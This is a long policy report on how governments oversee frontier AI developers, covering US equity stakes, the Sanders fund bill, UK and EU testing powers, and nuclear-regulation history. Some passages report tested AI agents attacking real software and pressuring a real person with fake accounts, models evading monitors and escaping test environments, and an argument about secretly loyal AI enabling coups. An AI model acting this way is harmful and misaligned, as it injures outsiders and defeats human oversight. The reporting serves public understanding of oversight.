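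When the Financial Times published its report, OpenAI was still waiting for the administration to accept a broad launch of GPT-5.6. Zuckerman, in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may be seeking insurance against regulation. Altman had raised the idea of a government stake more than a year earlier, so the delayed launch can't have been his only motive. But OpenAI expected to be worth up to $1 trillion when it went public, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI in talks with US govt for 5% stake*, so a 5% stake might be worth $50 billion. It is hard to regard a gift of that size to the officials holding up the company's product as entirely voluntary.

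A bill introduced by Senator Bernie Sanders in June 2026 would give the public half ownership of large AI companies through a one-time 50% tax, payable in shares, on those with annual sales above $200 million. A company with other businesses would first have to separate them from its AI business. Seven commissioners would vote the public's shares and could block decisions they thought harmful. The president would nominate them from a bipartisan list drawn up by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*).

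The bill's finances look shaky. Sanders expects the fund to hold $7 trillion in shares and pay out 5% of that a year, or $350 billion, which is a little over $1,000 per American. But Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) explains that the fund could not sell its shares, so the money would have to come from dividends. Since the fund would own half of each company, the companies would have to pay about $700 billion a year in total dividends, and Sanders concedes that many of them make no profit.

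Trump ruled out nationalising the leading developers in an interview with TIME on 28 September. Asked about taking shares in them, he replied, "I might. Maybe I could do that." The administration and Anthropic both denied having discussed a stake in the company (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). Sanders will have to reintroduce his bill in the new Congress in January, and Trump could veto it even if the Democratic majorities passed it.

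### What a safety order would cost the owner

Suppose the government owns 10% of Northgate, the imaginary developer, and investors value the company at $1 trillion, making the government's stake worth $100 billion. Government testers then find that Northgate's new model would help an amateur attack a power grid, and the government orders the company to hold the model back. Northgate's value falls to $800 billion, and the government's stake falls to $80 billion. The order has cost the public $20 billion on paper, about 2,000 times what Congress gives CAISI in a year.

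There are decent reasons to think the testers would ignore this. None of them would personally lose money, and the shares may recover once Northgate repairs the model. The government already has a similar interest in every company, because it taxes corporate profits at 21%. Anything that permanently cuts a profitable company's earnings reduces tax revenue, but American agencies still fine and restrict such companies.

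A fall in share price is visible the same afternoon, while lost taxes are spread over years and nobody can trace them to a single decision. Politicians also talk about share prices. Trump told TIME that the Intel stake had made the government about $60 billion, but even at Intel's record close on 22 June, the government's shares were worth about $61 billion, only $52 billion more than it had paid. By 6 November they were worth about $24 billion, according to *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning for Anyone* (Phillips, 2026). Both values include shares that Intel had not yet released to the government. No safety order caused that fall, but a president who boasts about a stake would probably notice if one of his agencies cut its value by $20 billion.

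An owner has some financial interest in safety, because a disaster would lower the share price. Suppose an attack using the new model would halve Northgate's value, costing the government $50 billion as a shareholder. The order costs $20 billion, and we assume for simplicity that it is certain to prevent the attack. A shareholder who cared only about money would support the order if the chance of an attack was above 40%. A regulator should act even if the chance was much lower, because most of the damage from a blackout would fall on people with no connection to Northgate.

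The risk therefore depends heavily on who holds the shares. Holding them in a separate fund whose managers cannot contact the testers would reduce it. Putting them in the Commerce Department, as with Intel, would give one cabinet secretary control of both the stake and the testing centre, along with the power to send another export-control letter.

### Degrees of control

*Soft nationalisation* is a gradual increase in government control over a company that stays in private hands. The Cairo Review predicts that the United States will increase its control over AI companies in several stages, and will consider a full takeover only if these stages fail or a crisis occurs.

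| Stage | What the state gains | American example |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Test results, incident reports and knowledge of large computing centres | President Biden's 2023 order that developers share safety-test results |
| Conditional permission | A say in which models come out and who may use them | The June 2026 export order against Anthropic |
| Operational integration | Priority use of models and chips, and secret joint development | Anthropic engineers working inside the National Security Agency |
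| Full nationalisation | Ownership and every important decision | None so far |

The American examples show that the government can combine several kinds of control without going through the stages in order. Carrying out the Pentagon's threat to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic would have taken the government further into operational integration. A passive stake like the one in Intel does not belong to any one stage. It gives the government a share of the gains but much less control than an export order does.

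A full takeover would be difficult. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. The government would also have to compensate the owners, which could cost trillions of dollars across the leading developers, and it might lose many of the researchers who made the companies valuable. According to the Cairo Review, Washington could still move closer to a takeover if AI abilities jumped dangerously, the military came to depend on a company's models, China made a breakthrough, or officials learned about a major training run too late.

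China's government has less need to take over companies because it can already steer them. State-backed investors hold special shares, often called golden shares, in the Chinese subsidiaries of some internet companies. The stake is usually about 1%, but it can come with a board seat and influence over content. In 2021 a state-backed investor took 1% of a major subsidiary of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok and a developer of AI models, and appointed one of the subsidiary's three directors. That stake gave the Chinese state more formal control than the American government got from its stake of almost 10% in Intel.

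The Communist Party also has committees inside private companies. Company law requires firms to let party members organise, and the party's rules call for a branch wherever at least three members work. These committees generally have no formal vote on business decisions, but senior managers may belong to them. The party can use them to make its wishes known and to hear about the company's plans early.

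Model registration gives the state control over releases. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the internet regulator before offering the public a generative AI service that could sway opinion. The rules also require the service's output to reflect "core socialist values". They don't apply to models that a company uses only in-house, so they give the state more control over what chatbots tell the public than insight into what developers are building.

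The Cairo Review adds that Beijing can steer companies by allocating computing power and government contracts, but that heavy-handed control could drive away the engineers it depends on. It finds no evidence that Chinese developers are deeply involved in military work, although the Pentagon lists Alibaba and Tencent as Chinese military companies. Chinese companies must answer to the state, but no opposition party or independent court can hold the state to account, for example by making the regulator explain why it refused a model.

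### What public ownership would add

The simplest argument for public ownership is that the public helped to create the technology. Joseph Blasi, who teaches corporate governance at Rutgers University, points out that AI companies rely on public data, research and infrastructure. The government could also share the gains through a tax, which Amodei prefers. But a growing company may reinvest all its earnings and report little taxable profit for years while its share price soars, so public shareholding would capture gains that a profits tax would miss.

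Fortune (2026) objects that a stake in companies losing tens of billions of dollars a year is "a bailout in a blazer". That is unfair to Altman's plan if the companies give the shares away, because the government would put in no money. The risk of a bailout would come later, if a developer ran short of cash and Congress wanted to keep the public's shares from becoming worthless. Sanders would forbid his fund from bailing companies out, but Congress could still do so with other money.

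Supporters also want control. Sanders says voting shares would let the public say no to harmful developments, including decisions that could destroy many jobs. Some Democrats see even the existing stakes as useful. Cato Institute's *Trump Equity Portfolio Hits 40* quotes Doug Farrar, a former Federal Trade Commission official, who described the government's stakes in the AI supply chain as "an important point of leverage" for a president who wants to regulate the industry. A shareholder can raise concerns before a dispute becomes a legal case. But unlike a law, which applies to every company and sets out its requirements in advance, an owner's leverage applies only to companies in the portfolio and can serve any purpose the owner likes.

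Security is one argument for going further. A government that owned the leading developers could protect the model weights directly, stop the companies from racing each other to release new models, and see every in-house model, including any that regulators would otherwise not know exist. But ownership would also leave nobody independent to check the government's work, and it would do little about a race with China.

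Ownership can also distort competition, for instance if a procurement office favours a supplier that the government partly owns. Altman's plan would reduce this problem among the largest developers, since the government would own 5% of each. But it could put new competitors at a greater disadvantage, because a government with an $800 billion stake in the established companies would have a reason to protect them.

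The most serious objection to nationalisation is that it could remove a check on political power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that anyone who wanted to seize a country has so far needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who could refuse. If AI systems did their work, a leader would need far fewer willing people. The danger is greater if the systems are openly or secretly loyal to one person, or if a small group has exclusive access to the most capable ones. The paper applies this argument to company executives as well as heads of government. While AI companies and the government are separate, each can obstruct the other. If Anthropic had been nationalised when it refused the Pentagon's terms in February, the government could have dismissed its head the same day.

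This objection is weak against a passive 5% stake held in an independent fund, but very strong against full nationalisation under a president. Private ownership is risky too, since a few executives could abuse a model far stronger than any on sale. Sanders's commission would spread power more widely than presidential or private control, because Congress would draw up the list of nominees and the Senate would confirm them. But the commissioners would need legal protection from dismissal that the courts would uphold. Otherwise a president could remove them, as Trump removed the inspectors general, and control half the votes in every large AI company in the country.

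## Britain and the European Union: testing by agreement and enforcement by law

Britain and the European Union oversee largely the same American companies in different ways. Britain has a well-funded institute that tests models with their developers' consent but has no legal power over those companies. The EU has the AI Act, which lets the European Commission demand documents, examine models, order changes and fine developers. So far, the British institute has told the public much more about what the models can do than the Commission has.

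### A British institute with money but no powers

The British government founded the AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025, a few months before the Trump administration renamed its American counterpart, now called CAISI. According to Mint's *AI oversight*, AISI has more than 100 technical staff and an annual budget of about £66 million, compared with $10 million for CAISI. Many of AISI's staff took a pay cut to join, including some who came from the companies whose models they now test.

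AISI can't demand a model, delay a release or fine anyone, because Parliament has never given it statutory powers. The Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding rules for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) criticised the party for not having introduced a bill more than a year after the election. In September 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill drafted by the campaign group ControlAI. It would ban superintelligence, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), but bills from individual MPs rarely pass without the government's support.

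Until July 2026 AISI belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The same department ran the Sovereign AI Unit, which has up to £500 million to invest in British AI. The unit has invested in Isomorphic Labs, which, like Google DeepMind, belongs to Alphabet. So one department tested Google's models and held a stake in a sister company.

Andy Burnham abolished DSIT when he became prime minister on 20 July. The investment unit went to the business department and AISI went to the prime minister's own part of the Cabinet Office, Computer Weekly reported in *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*. This put some distance between the testers and the investors, but the testers now share a department with the officials who promote AI to the rest of government. The Cabinet Office took charge of getting civil servants to use AI, and it houses a new AI Taskforce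 meant to "unlock the opportunities" of AI for growth, according to its *Machinery of Government changes*.

In September the two bodies came closer still when Jade Leung became both vice-chair of AISI and security adviser to the taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). Her role as adviser may get AISI's warnings heard by people who would otherwise think mainly about growth. It also gives someone who helps run the tests a part in the government's AI strategy.

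### Three memoranda with the companies it tests

In 2025 DSIT signed a memorandum with each of the three leading developers. The first was the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities*, followed by the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* and the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities*. None is legally binding. Each is a short document that covers public services, economic benefits and AISI's research together.

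| Company | What the government hopes to gain | What AISI is to receive |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (February) | AI in online public services, support for start-ups, help with infrastructure | Continued joint research on abilities and security risks |
| OpenAI (July) | AI tools for areas such as justice, defence and education, possible investment in data-centre zones | Possibly a new programme for sharing technical information |
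| Google DeepMind (December) | Gemini models for departments and schools, automated laboratories, scientific tools for researchers | "Priority technical access" to frontier models and joint research |

The government's commercial dealings with AI companies have gone further than the memoranda. DSIT chose Anthropic to build and pilot an assistant for GOV.UK, the government's main website. The assistant will start by helping people find work. Officials were already using OpenAI's GPT-4o to sort public responses to consultations when OpenAI signed its memorandum. DSIT (2025) announced the Google DeepMind agreement in a press release that also promoted the £24.25 billion of private investment committed to British technology in a single month.

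Under the conflict-of-interest clause in the Google DeepMind memorandum, taking part will neither help nor harm the company in competitions for government contracts, and neither side intends to do anything that would create an organisational conflict in future procurement. The clause protects Google's competitors, but it does not address the possibility that a minister who wants a data centre might prefer AISI to publish a critical report only after the investor has signed.

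Such a minister would have reason to be nervous, because OpenAI pulled out of a planned British data-centre campus earlier in 2026, citing regulation and high energy costs, according to The Straits Times' *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet*. Engadget's *OpenAI is getting closer with the UK government* suggests another source of leverage, since regulators who depend on a company's tools may come to favour that company. AISI has also agreed to publish jointly with Google DeepMind. Shared work is normal in science, and AISI probably learns a lot from it, but outsiders should read a joint paper differently from a test report.

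So far there is better evidence of AISI's independence than of favouritism. In August 2026, during one of its tests, agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to real software outside the test, then created fake accounts to pressure a person into approving it. AISI published this, although it also reflected badly on its own precautions. In a follow-up experiment, the testers gave the model a summary of its actions so far and repeatedly edited it to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model attacked just as often, and sometimes agreed that an attack would be harmful before carrying it out. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* also reports Anthropic's reply that its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately.

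Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public. An institute that put investment and government contracts first would probably not have published then. CAISI has published no comparable report on an American model since its June pause.

### What the institute tells the public

The AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes specific results about named models. On 1 December it reported on tests using Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted vulnerabilities. Security specialists had reviewed the design, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both breached the network. OpenAI let AISI switch off the models' hacking safeguards for the test, so AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results do not show how the public versions perform.

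The next day the AI Security Institute published a less dramatic but probably more important finding in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Developers often use one AI model to monitor another by reading its actions and its written reasoning. The monitor can stop an agent before it does harm, but only if the actions or the reasoning reveal the plan. The paper draws on tests of models before their release and finds that this monitoring is becoming less dependable. Newer models solve more hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and they are better at controlling what the reasoning reveals when asked to. When testers told them to escape from weak simulated test environments, recent models more often evaded a monitor that could see only their actions.

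In the accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that some of these properties are weakening faster than they expected. No single developer could easily have produced this evidence, because it required comparable tests of several companies' unreleased models. The finding is also unwelcome to all of these companies, since monitoring is one of the main protections they offer customers.

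AISI also advises the government. On 29 November it wrote to Burnham that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. The prime minister's office published the letter the next day. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, Burnham quoted it to a parliamentary committee while setting out plans for a G20 agreement on AI in 2027. The letter supported his argument, so its quick release is weak evidence that his office would publish an embarrassing one. Without a statute that protects AISI's right to publish, a British prime minister could silence it about as easily as the White House silenced CAISI.

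### What the AI Act lets the Commission do

The EU's rules for frontier developers cover *general-purpose AI models*, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies build into their products. Every provider must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. Providers of the most advanced models, in practice those that used more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations in training, must also test them, reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect them from theft. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

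Suppose the AI Office suspects that Northgate, the imaginary developer, has understated its new model's hacking ability. Article 91 of the Act lets the Office request the company's safety documents and test results. The Office must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn Northgate that it can be fined for false or incomplete answers.

If the answers are not enough, the Commission can itself evaluate the model under Article 92. It can also do this to investigate a large-scale risk, particularly after a warning from its panel of scientists. It may demand access to the model, including source code, and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. CAISI and AISI have to ask for such access, whereas Northgate would be breaking the law if it refused the Commission.

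If the evaluation raises serious, substantiated concerns, the Commission can require Northgate under Article 93 to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can first hold talks with the company, accept commitments from it and make them binding.

Finally, a company that breaks the rules intentionally or negligently can be fined up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit is higher when turnover exceeds €500 million. If Northgate's turnover is €20 billion, its maximum fine is €600 million. A start-up with a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to €15 million, because 3% of its turnover is only €3 million.

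For a large company, the maximum fine amounts to about 11 days' sales, which a developer racing its competitors might consider affordable. Withdrawal from the European market could cost more. If Northgate earns a fifth of its revenue in the EU, or €4 billion a year, a two-month withdrawal would cost it about €670 million. Edwin Weijdema of the data company Veeam expects corrective orders to outnumber big fines in the first year and to hurt companies more (Help Net Security, *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*, 2026).

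Northgate could challenge a decision in the EU's courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. It would have a written decision based on a published law, which Anthropic lacked for much of 12 June. The EU procedure also takes longer. The American government got two models taken offline in an afternoon, while the Commission might struggle to complete a request, an evaluation and a round of talks in a month.

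Under the Act, developers can release a model without a licence or other approval from the Commission, although Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. The law applies mainly to models on the EU market, and its preamble excludes some models that a company uses only internally. A model that Northgate keeps for its own engineers may therefore fall outside the rules until it reaches customers.

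Later amendments have changed little in this part of the Act. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed the rules for high-risk uses, such as sorting job applicants, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. High-risk systems inside regulated products, such as medical devices, have until August 2028. The package also banned, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

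### The AI Office's first four months

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which seems less likely because it was a Saturday. Some of the requests concerned safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models already in use. The Commission did not name the recipients, but its vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. Over 30 other companies received requests because they had not published summaries of their training data and had not joined informal talks.

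In September a journalist asked the Commission about the incidents in which OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environments. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that developers should "get their house in order" and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models. According to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026), this was the first time anyone in Brussels had publicly raised a recall over particular incidents. The Commission is also building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). By early December there were no public reports of a fine or recall under these powers.

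Insiders can also report problems to the AI Office anonymously through a secure inbox and answer follow-up questions there. Companies that build products on someone else's model can complain about the model's developer. The public has a complaints tool too, but it does not cover the duties of general-purpose model providers, the part of the Act that matters most for frontier developers.

The Commission also has a dual mandate, because its AI Office, which is not an independent regulator, both enforces the Act and promotes European AI. Virkkunen's title covers "tech sovereignty" as well as security and democracy. Since most frontier developers are American, the Commission has less reason than Washington to protect them, but it might go easier on a European developer such as Mistral, or on an American one during trade talks. In July it fined Google €890 million under a separate competition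 law, so it is at least willing to penalise a large American company.

### Who wrote the code of practice

The Act describes developers' duties in general terms, and a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 fills in the details. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Following it gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act, while those that do not sign must show this by other means. A separate code on labelling AI-generated content has over 180 signatories.

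Under the safety chapter, developers should assess risks before releasing a model, use outside evaluators in many cases and report serious incidents quickly. For example, they should make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. That deadline would have been of limited use in OpenAI's case, because the company did not recognise its own incident until July.

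The Commission's first list of signatories to the code, published in August 2025, included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code went beyond the Act. No Chinese developer was on the list.

Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, and around 1,000 people and organisations took part. In April 2025 two groups that monitor lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, reported that model developers had attended special workshops with the experts, while most other participants had to rely on written comments and large online meetings. Between drafts, the experts moved large-scale illegal discrimination from the list of risks that every signatory had to assess to an optional list, a change some companies wanted.

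It is harder to show that lobbying caused the change. The drafters had to consult developers in detail because nobody else knew whether a proposed test was feasible, and some experts thought discrimination belonged under other parts of the Act. The final code kept outside evaluation, and Meta disliked the code enough to refuse to sign it. The companies clearly had better access than their critics, but they did not dictate the text.

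The Act has stricter rules for the scientific panel that advises the AI Office. The panel can have up to 60 members, who must be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. They may not take instructions from anyone and must publish a declaration of their interests. The panel can send the Commission a formal warning, called a qualified alert, when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, but the Commission decides whether to act.

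These rules would exclude most of Trump's science council and may also exclude some of the people who know the models best. The Act does not settle whether a professor whose laboratory accepts a grant from Google counts as independent, but the declaration should at least make the grant public.

### Military and intelligence uses

The AI Act does not apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whether the user is a ministry or a private contractor. The main reason is that the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states. Governments would also have been unlikely to accept inspectors from Brussels in their intelligence agencies.

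As a result, the Act would not have covered either of the uses disputed by Anthropic and the Pentagon. The AI Office would have no say if a European intelligence service used a model to connect millions of records about ordinary citizens, or if an army used one to select targets. If Northgate sells the same model to civilian customers, the Commission can still examine the model, but not what the intelligence service does with it. A version built only for an army would probably fall entirely outside the Act.

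The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. Suppose a European border service uses Northgate's model both to assess visa applications and to look for foreign spies. The Act still applies to the system because assessing visas is civilian work. But the service could buy a second system, use it to read travellers' messages and classify the whole programme as national security. Interior ministry officials would make the initial decision on that classification, and travellers might never learn enough to challenge it.

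National courts, parliamentary committees and the European Court of Human Rights can still review such programmes, but they tend to be slow. In 2013 campaigners complained to the human rights court about Britain's mass interception of communications, and the court's final ruling that the system had violated privacy rights came in 2021. None of these bodies has technical staff like AISI's, who could tell a judge how much a model adds to old surveillance powers.

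### Germany builds its own institute

On 8 June 2026 Germany's National Security Council, chaired by Chancellor Friedrich Merz, decided to set up an AI security institute. It will study models' abilities and risks, especially for cybersecurity, and work with similar bodies abroad. It is also supposed to check whether German law is adequate for a crisis, according to Die Zeit's *Bundesregierung gründet Sicherheitsinstitut für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). Three weeks later AISI announced a joint British-German statement on cooperation.

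The AI Office already has the power to evaluate models, but the law it enforces excludes national security, and Germany wants its own institute to advise on that subject. In *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026) note that the new body's scope is still unsettled. They argue for organising it as a GmbH, a state-owned private limited company, so that it could pay more than the civil service does.

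The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenights an AI Safety Institute* reports that the industry association Bitkom also wants higher salaries and wants Germany to follow the British model closely. An institute on that model would have good engineers but no power to demand access. Bitkom's members include large technology companies, so its support for the model is unsurprising, but it is probably right about salaries. If the institute reports mainly to security officials, Germany will also have to decide early what the institute may publish.

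### Whether foreign testers can still get American models

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and did not give it to AISI. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says this was the first time AISI had missed the pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the company had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access.

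Later that month Politico reported that the office of Sean Cairncross, the US national cyber director, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their newest models until the US government had tested them. A senior American official said that Washington wanted to secure its own systems first and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, which relays Politico's report, also cites de Zoete's earlier letter to the parliamentary committee, which said that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. The official's account and de Zoete's can both be true if American testers had finished with that model before AISI tested it.

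AISI may have missed Mythos 5.1 for a reason other than the request. The terms that ended the June export order required Anthropic to limit the previous version, Mythos 5, to approved American organisations, and it may have applied the same limit to Mythos 5.1. There is no evidence that Anthropic was retaliating for AISI's August report on Mythos 5.

AISI's access improved in the autumn. In October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not name any Anthropic model. Narayan expected the access to continue but added that a country relying on foreign technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* in The Indian Express. AISI's December report on GPT-6.2 Astra shows that it still gets deep access to OpenAI's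 models.

No published American rule bars foreign institutes from testing models, and in practice they seem to have to wait rather than being refused. But the length of the wait is unpublished, and nobody outside the government knows whether the voluntary framework regulates it. Companies also have good reason to obey a request from officials who have already used export controls once. The June order covered every foreign person, so, read literally, it applied to AISI's testers too.

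Washington's reason is serious. A model that is very good at finding software flaws is most dangerous before defenders can use it, and every additional copy or user adds some risk of a leak. But AISI is a tester in an allied country, not a customer, and the developers credit it in their safety documents with finding weaknesses in GPT-5.6 and Mythos. If American officials delay its work until shortly before a launch, companies have less time to fix what it finds. British hospitals and ministries also use much of the same software as American ones.

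The EU's legal powers offer limited protection. The Commission can demand access to a model on the European market, but a model restricted to American organisations may never enter that market. In September the Commission would not say which model versions were available in the EU. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was reportedly going to receive Mythos, but the agency could not confirm this.

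An American developer could face contradictory orders if the Commission demanded access to a model and a new American export order forbade it. Refusing the Commission would risk a fine of up to 3% of turnover, while disobeying the Commerce Department could bring criminal charges at home. The company would therefore probably obey the Commerce Department and, if necessary, withdraw the model from Europe.

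## Three earlier cases: nuclear power, aircraft certification and telephone surveillance

The government offices that test frontier models are only about three years old, so it is too early to see how working closely with the companies will affect the offices. Nuclear power, aircraft certification and telephone surveillance in the United States have much longer histories, and official investigators have had access to many of the internal papers.

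### The agency that promoted and policed nuclear power

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) began in 1946 as the manager of a government monopoly on atomic energy. In 1954 Congress opened nuclear power to private companies and made the AEC responsible for both promoting commercial reactors and protecting the public from them, in addition to its weapons work. The rush to develop commercial reactors came more from fear that Britain or the Soviet Union would get ahead than from a shortage of electricity, according to the official history, *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010).

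In January 1956 a group of power companies applied to build an advanced type of reactor within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's outside safety advisers reported that they had too little information to be sure it could run there without endangering the public. While the application was still pending, the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress he planned to attend the groundbreaking. The AEC refused to show the advisers' report to Michigan's governor and offered it to its congressional overseers only if they kept it confidential. It then granted a conditional construction permit by three votes to one. Commissioner Harold Vance, who voted in favour, admitted that the AEC would not ordinarily grant one before it was satisfied about safety, but said waiting "might delay a very important program".

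The commissioners could still refuse an operating licence once the company had finished building and testing, but refusing is harder when the reactor already exists. The plant opened, and part of its fuel melted in 1966, though nobody was hurt.

In 1957 Congress responded to the permit by giving the safety advisers a basis in law, making their reports on licences public and requiring a public hearing on every reactor. The AEC disliked these changes but accepted them because they were in a bill it badly wanted, which gave reactor owners $500 million of government accident insurance. Congressional staff had also considered splitting the agency but advised against it, mainly because they doubted that a purely regulatory body could recruit qualified people.

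The AEC also handled bad news badly in 1971. Its researchers had tested emergency cooling on a nine-inch model of a reactor core, and about 90% of the emergency water escaped through the simulated leak without reaching the core. The model differed a lot from a real reactor, and the AEC's staff had some reason to think they could solve the problem. But power companies wanted faster licences, and the AEC was seeking President Nixon's support for a new type of reactor. It tried to keep the results quiet and withheld them even from the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw it in Congress. The public hearings eventually held on emergency cooling took 135 days and exposed disagreements among the AEC's own experts.

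The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* relays a description of this committee as one of the most powerful in the history of Congress. But the committee had spent years pressing the AEC to get reactors built faster, so the agency had little reason to expect it to welcome a finding that would delay them.

The AEC also underfunded its regulators. They received 3.8% of its spending on developing and regulating civilian reactors in 1969, and still only 14% in 1974. The Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974) gives these figures and calls the regulatory division "weak and undernourished". Between 1965 and 1970 the division's staff grew by half while its caseload grew sevenfold.

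### What the split changed

President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974, and two new agencies replaced the AEC in January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and safety, while the other agency, later absorbed by the Energy Department, took over research and promotion. The NRC made the final decisions on safety questions and had its own research staff. Nuclear companies now had to report defects promptly.

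Nearly all of the NRC's first employees came from the AEC and kept their old habits. In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, the operators misread what was happening, and about half the reactor's core melted. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the NRC was so preoccupied with licensing that it had not put safety first. One NRC commissioner told the investigators that the agency was still "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry". Similar malfunctions had occurred at other plants, but nobody had put the reports together. The split had made stricter regulation possible, but much of it came only after the accident, when the NRC set up an office to put such reports together, tightened operator training and decided to station at least two inspectors at every plant.

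In May 2025, President Trump made the opposite complaint, that the NRC had become too strict, in the executive order *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025). He noted that companies completed 133 of the reactors the government authorised between 1954 and 1978, but that only two of those authorised since then have entered commercial operation. He blamed the NRC for trying to eliminate remote risks while ignoring the harm of having less nuclear power.

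The number of reactors is weaker evidence than it looks. Power companies stopped ordering new plants after 1978 and cancelled many they had already ordered, so for years the NRC had few new designs to turn down. Strict rules probably added to the costs that put buyers off, but so did construction delays and high interest rates. The evidence that the NRC is slow is better. Stein's *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate* reports that since 2019 the commissioners have taken an average of 270 days to vote on their staff's proposals, although their procedures allow at most 60.

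Trump's order gives the NRC 18 months to decide on a new reactor and adds "facilitating nuclear power" to its mission. Congress had already told the agency in 2024 not to limit nuclear power unnecessarily, and a regulator that ignored the benefits of what it regulates would make bad decisions. Still, the order restores a mild version of the dual mandate to promote and regulate nuclear power, which Congress abolished in 1974.

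The NRC's independence from the president has also shrunk. In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic appointee whose term ran until 2029. A year later, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that Congress could not limit the president's power to fire members of the Federal Trade Commission. The law had allowed their removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance (National Law Review, *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor*, 2026). NRC commissioners are protected in nearly the same words. *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies* (Clark, Cheuk and Farah, 2026) quotes critics who fear that the NRC could be a target.

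In November 2026 the NRC published a rule that narrows the work of its safety advisers, the committee whose doubts the AEC overrode in 1956. According to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026), the advisers will no longer regularly review the agency's safety research or have a right to a reply within 90 days when they recommend a new rule. The NRC's chairman says the change will focus them on new and important problems. The rule takes effect in February 2027 unless the agency receives significant objections by 17 December.

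The NRC has also begun to accept test data from reactor projects run by the Energy Department and the Pentagon. It promises to keep reviewing each application independently, but FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* quotes Commissioner Bradley Crowell's warning that the agency is losing its most experienced people. The NRC would struggle to review another department's work independently without them.

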